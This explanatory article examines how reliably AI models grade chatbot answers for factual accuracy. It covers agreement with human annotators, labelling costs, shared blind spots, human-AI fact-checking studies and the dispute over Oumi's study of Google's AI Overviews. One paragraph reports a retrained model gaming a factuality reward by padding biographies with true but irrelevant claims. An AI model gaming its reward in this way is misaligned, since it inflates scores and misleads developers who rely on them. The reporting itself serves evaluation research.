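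| Grader | Labels that differed from the human's, reference must support everything | Labels that differed, only false content counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 385 of 900 | 123 of 900 |
| GPT-5-mini | 270 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 127 | 112 |
| Llama-3-8B | 324 | 286 |

Under the first set of instructions, GPT-5.4 labelled nearly every answer from one of the models a hallucination, including 144 of the 147 that the human annotator considered correct. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently interpreted the same instructions more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it shows that a strong model can still be a poor grader if its instructions are ambiguous. Llama-3-8B remained a poor grader even with better instructions, going from flagging too many answers to missing most of the hallucinations from one model.

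Even with the better instructions, the best grader's labels differed from the human's in about one case in eight. Some of those differences may be human mistakes, since the comparison relied on one person's labels.

Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers on 1,738 of the Japanese claims. The models labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The scores below are macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight however rare it is. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.31.

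| What the model received with the claim | Range for the six models |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.44–0.60 |
| The passage that people had used to decide | 0.69–0.77 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.71 |

The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, did well when they had to choose among pages, while most of the smaller open models did much worse. But the test was easier than a real search, because the researchers made sure that the extract from any page the annotators had cited contained the deciding passage. The test therefore doesn't measure how often an automatic fact-checker would fail to find such a page.

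All six models were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on related details. With a long extract from the right page, Sonnet 5 got 67% of the direct answers right and 77% of the details. Its overall accuracy of 75% was the highest of the six, but a developer who looked only at that figure would miss its lower accuracy on the claims that matter most to users.

When the open models also received the original question and the chatbot's whole answer, they labelled far more claims as supported. For LLM-jp-4, the share rose from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. The commercial models changed little. Giving the open models the full answer removed much of the benefit of splitting it into claims.

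### Labelling 34,000 claims for USD 50

AI graders are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Dentan and colleagues labelled MUCH, their collection of short answers in four languages, by having GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each judge 34,145 claims against extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page. This cost about USD 50, or 0.15 cents per claim. Niwa and colleagues paid about USD 7.50 to have three people check one claim. That is roughly 5,000 times as much, though their annotators had no page known to contain the answer.

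Dentan and colleagues kept only answers for which the two models agreed on every claim, which removed 24% of the answers and 39% of the claims. In a sample of the remaining answers, the models' labels reached a kappa of 0.82 with one human annotator and 0.85 with the other, while the two annotators reached 0.92 with each other. They conclude that the automatic labels are nearly as consistent with human judgement as people are with each other. That is slightly generous, because the labels matched the annotators less well than the annotators matched each other, even after the claims on which the models disagreed were removed.

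Discarding difficult answers makes sense when researchers need a clean test set. A company measuring how often its chatbot is wrong can't do the same, because the difficult answers may contain many of the errors. It could have people check those answers instead.

An automatic grader can also be unreliable on single answers and still give a fairly accurate average. *LongSearchEval* (2026) compares automatic and human scores for 946 groups of answers from chatbots with web search. The automatic scores were off by 4.9 points on average, but the errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the overall average was less than one point too high. When neither the grader nor the human reviewers scored two models' answers as tied, they agreed on which was better in 56 of 60 tasks. This is accurate enough for many comparisons between models, but less useful for checking whether a particular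 answer is true.

A grader's average scores are no longer safe to rely on when developers train a model to raise them, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an attempt to reproduce five such training methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which had reported large improvements. When a model was retrained with that method, 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, which the reward had counted as correct. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points across the methods that produced long answers. The retraining was only a tenth as long as the original, so it doesn't disprove the published gains, but it shows how irrelevant claims can raise a factuality score.

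### Do graders share the chatbots' blind spots?

The main argument against AI graders is that they resemble the models they grade. They learned from much of the same text, so a fact too rare for the chatbot to learn is probably unfamiliar to the grader too. Web search helps only if it finds the right page, and a grader that uses the same search index as the chatbot will lack the same pages.

The risk is greatest when a grader checks one model's output only against another's. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses no outside sources. It turns each fact in an answer into a question, asks a model and compares the reply with the original answer. In the paper's example, the original answer dates Argentina's World Cup wins to 1978, 1986 and 2006. The second reply gives 2022 instead of 2006, so the detector flags the date. If the model had repeated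 2006, the detector would probably have accepted the error.

Several models from different companies can all make the same mistake. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a fact-checker that gets its evidence from Google's AI Mode, which uses a language model to summarise search results. The researchers looked for claims on which models from Meta, Google and OpenAI all contradicted the human label, and took this disagreement as a sign that the evidence behind the label was outdated or incomplete. One claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. The human label was "true", but all three models judged the claim false after reading that officials had later reversed their advice.

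The human label was right. Jerome Adams, then Surgeon General, had tweeted in February 2020 that masks were "NOT effective" for the general public. The advice was later reversed, but he had still said it. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that three people reviewed 100 such disagreements and largely agreed that the newer evidence was better, so the models may have been right about many of the others.

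Defenders of AI graders reply that people make mistakes too, and often miss errors that a grader finds. OpenAI had people judge claims its grader had extracted from GPT-5's answers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. OpenAI doesn't say how many disagreements it inspected or how often the grader was right. The people also saw only the claims the grader had extracted, so the comparison can't reveal errors in claims it left out.

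AI graders can also find mistakes in human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to flag suspicious labels in tests for fact-checkers, and researchers then examined the flagged cases by hand. This division of work is sensible because nobody could recheck every label and the models' verdicts weren't final.

The SAFE and OpenAI comparisons examine only claims on which the AI grader and the person disagree, so nobody rechecks an invented study that both accept. A better test compares each with labels from a separate source and checks whether they fail on the same claims.

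### When an AI assistant helps a person

Google DeepMind ran such a test in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that skilled human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI grader searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times. The grader's label was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for fact-checking skill.

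The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which means about 30 more correct verdicts.

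Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. They gave some people only search results, and others selected quotations, the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence, in various combinations:

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | People did better (79% right, up from 71%) | No clear effect |
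| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | People did much better (86% right) | People did worse than without help |
| Verdict and confidence | People did better | People did worse than without help |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the selected quotations, shown with the search results, improved accuracy overall. They gave people something to judge for themselves. A verdict with reasons or a confidence score led people to follow the AI even when it was wrong, and warnings that it might be mistaken did not prevent this.

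When more people checked the uncertain sentences using quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the gain over the earlier 89.3%, because people from previous rounds could take part again. In a later round, combining the AI with more experienced people working unaided gave 90.3%. By then, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

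Experts may benefit more from seeing an AI's argument. Huang and colleagues later had AI agents challenge the labels their PhD students had chosen. An agent that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and the student decided whose case was better. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the students' accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

The tasks were different, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The students knew the field and compared the AI's case with an existing one, while Jain and colleagues' participants were not specialists and judged the sentences on which the AI was least reliable. The students also returned to the same claims, so extra time could explain part of their improvement.

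Contracts that forbid checkers from using chatbots protect companies from copied verdicts, but they can also rule out useful help. An employer could instead supply quotations with links and withhold the AI's verdict, at least until the checker has recorded their own.

### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026, the New York Times reported that Google's AI Overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten, in an article republished by The Star as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). The report relied on tests by Oumi, an AI start-up, which used questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. Oumi found that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

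Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA's answer key contained errors, and that the questions didn't reflect what people search for.

The first objection has to be considered separately for each of the two graders Oumi used. GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited pages supported every claim (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) objects that HallOumi had assessed accuracy, which seems to confuse the two graders.

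Comparing an overview with a known answer is one of the easier jobs for a grader. Google's overview was asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame and answered that there was no record of it, although it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. A grader given the correct year can easily mark that answer wrong. But even a small grading error matters when so few answers are wrong. If GPT-5 misjudged 3% of correct overviews and 3% of incorrect ones, a measured error rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 6%.

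The figures on source support are less certain. Webb reports that the cited sources supported 67% of the claims, and that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. HallOumi++ was given only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would have marked a claim unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Oumi checked its grader by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes, but at three claims per overview, that check covered only about 75 claims.

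The sample was also smaller than the press coverage suggests. The Times reported 4,326 searches, the full size of SimpleQA, but Webb's February results cover only 1,609 because Oumi kept only overviews whose cited passages it could retrieve. His direct comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 covers just 158 questions. On those, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all overviews, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

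Google's objection to the answer key has more substance than Webb allows. Google prefers *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), its own cleaned version with 1,000 questions. It removed most of the missing questions (3,108) to avoid duplicates, respect publishers' wishes or balance the topics, not because they were faulty. But of the 1,218 that remained, it removed 101 while resolving conflicts between sources and 44 while setting acceptable ranges for numerical answers. During those two steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4%.

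Webb points out that Gemini models score about the same on both versions, which suggests that the errors hardly matter. But Google's last step was to remove 73 questions to make the test harder, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 55.6% and hid most of the improvement. That model answered from memory, so the effect on AI Overviews may differ. Still, when only 9% of answers are marked wrong, faulty reference answers could account for a noticeable part of that 9%.

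The third objection is also partly right. Ortiz reports that OpenAI chose questions that had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to hallucinate, so they are probably harder than ordinary searches. That undermines the Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which applies the error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, including the many that produce no overview. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called this objection "somewhat valid" but said outside evaluations were crucial to avoid conflicts of interest.

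A larger human check could have settled the argument about AI grading. Oumi's February results contain 4,876 claims. At the price Niwa and colleagues paid, people could have checked all of them for about USD 37,000, or a random 500 for less than USD 4,000. If the grader was wrong on 5% of claims, checking 500 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Google could do the same with real searches, which outsiders can't see. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had disputed Oumi's study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures of its own.
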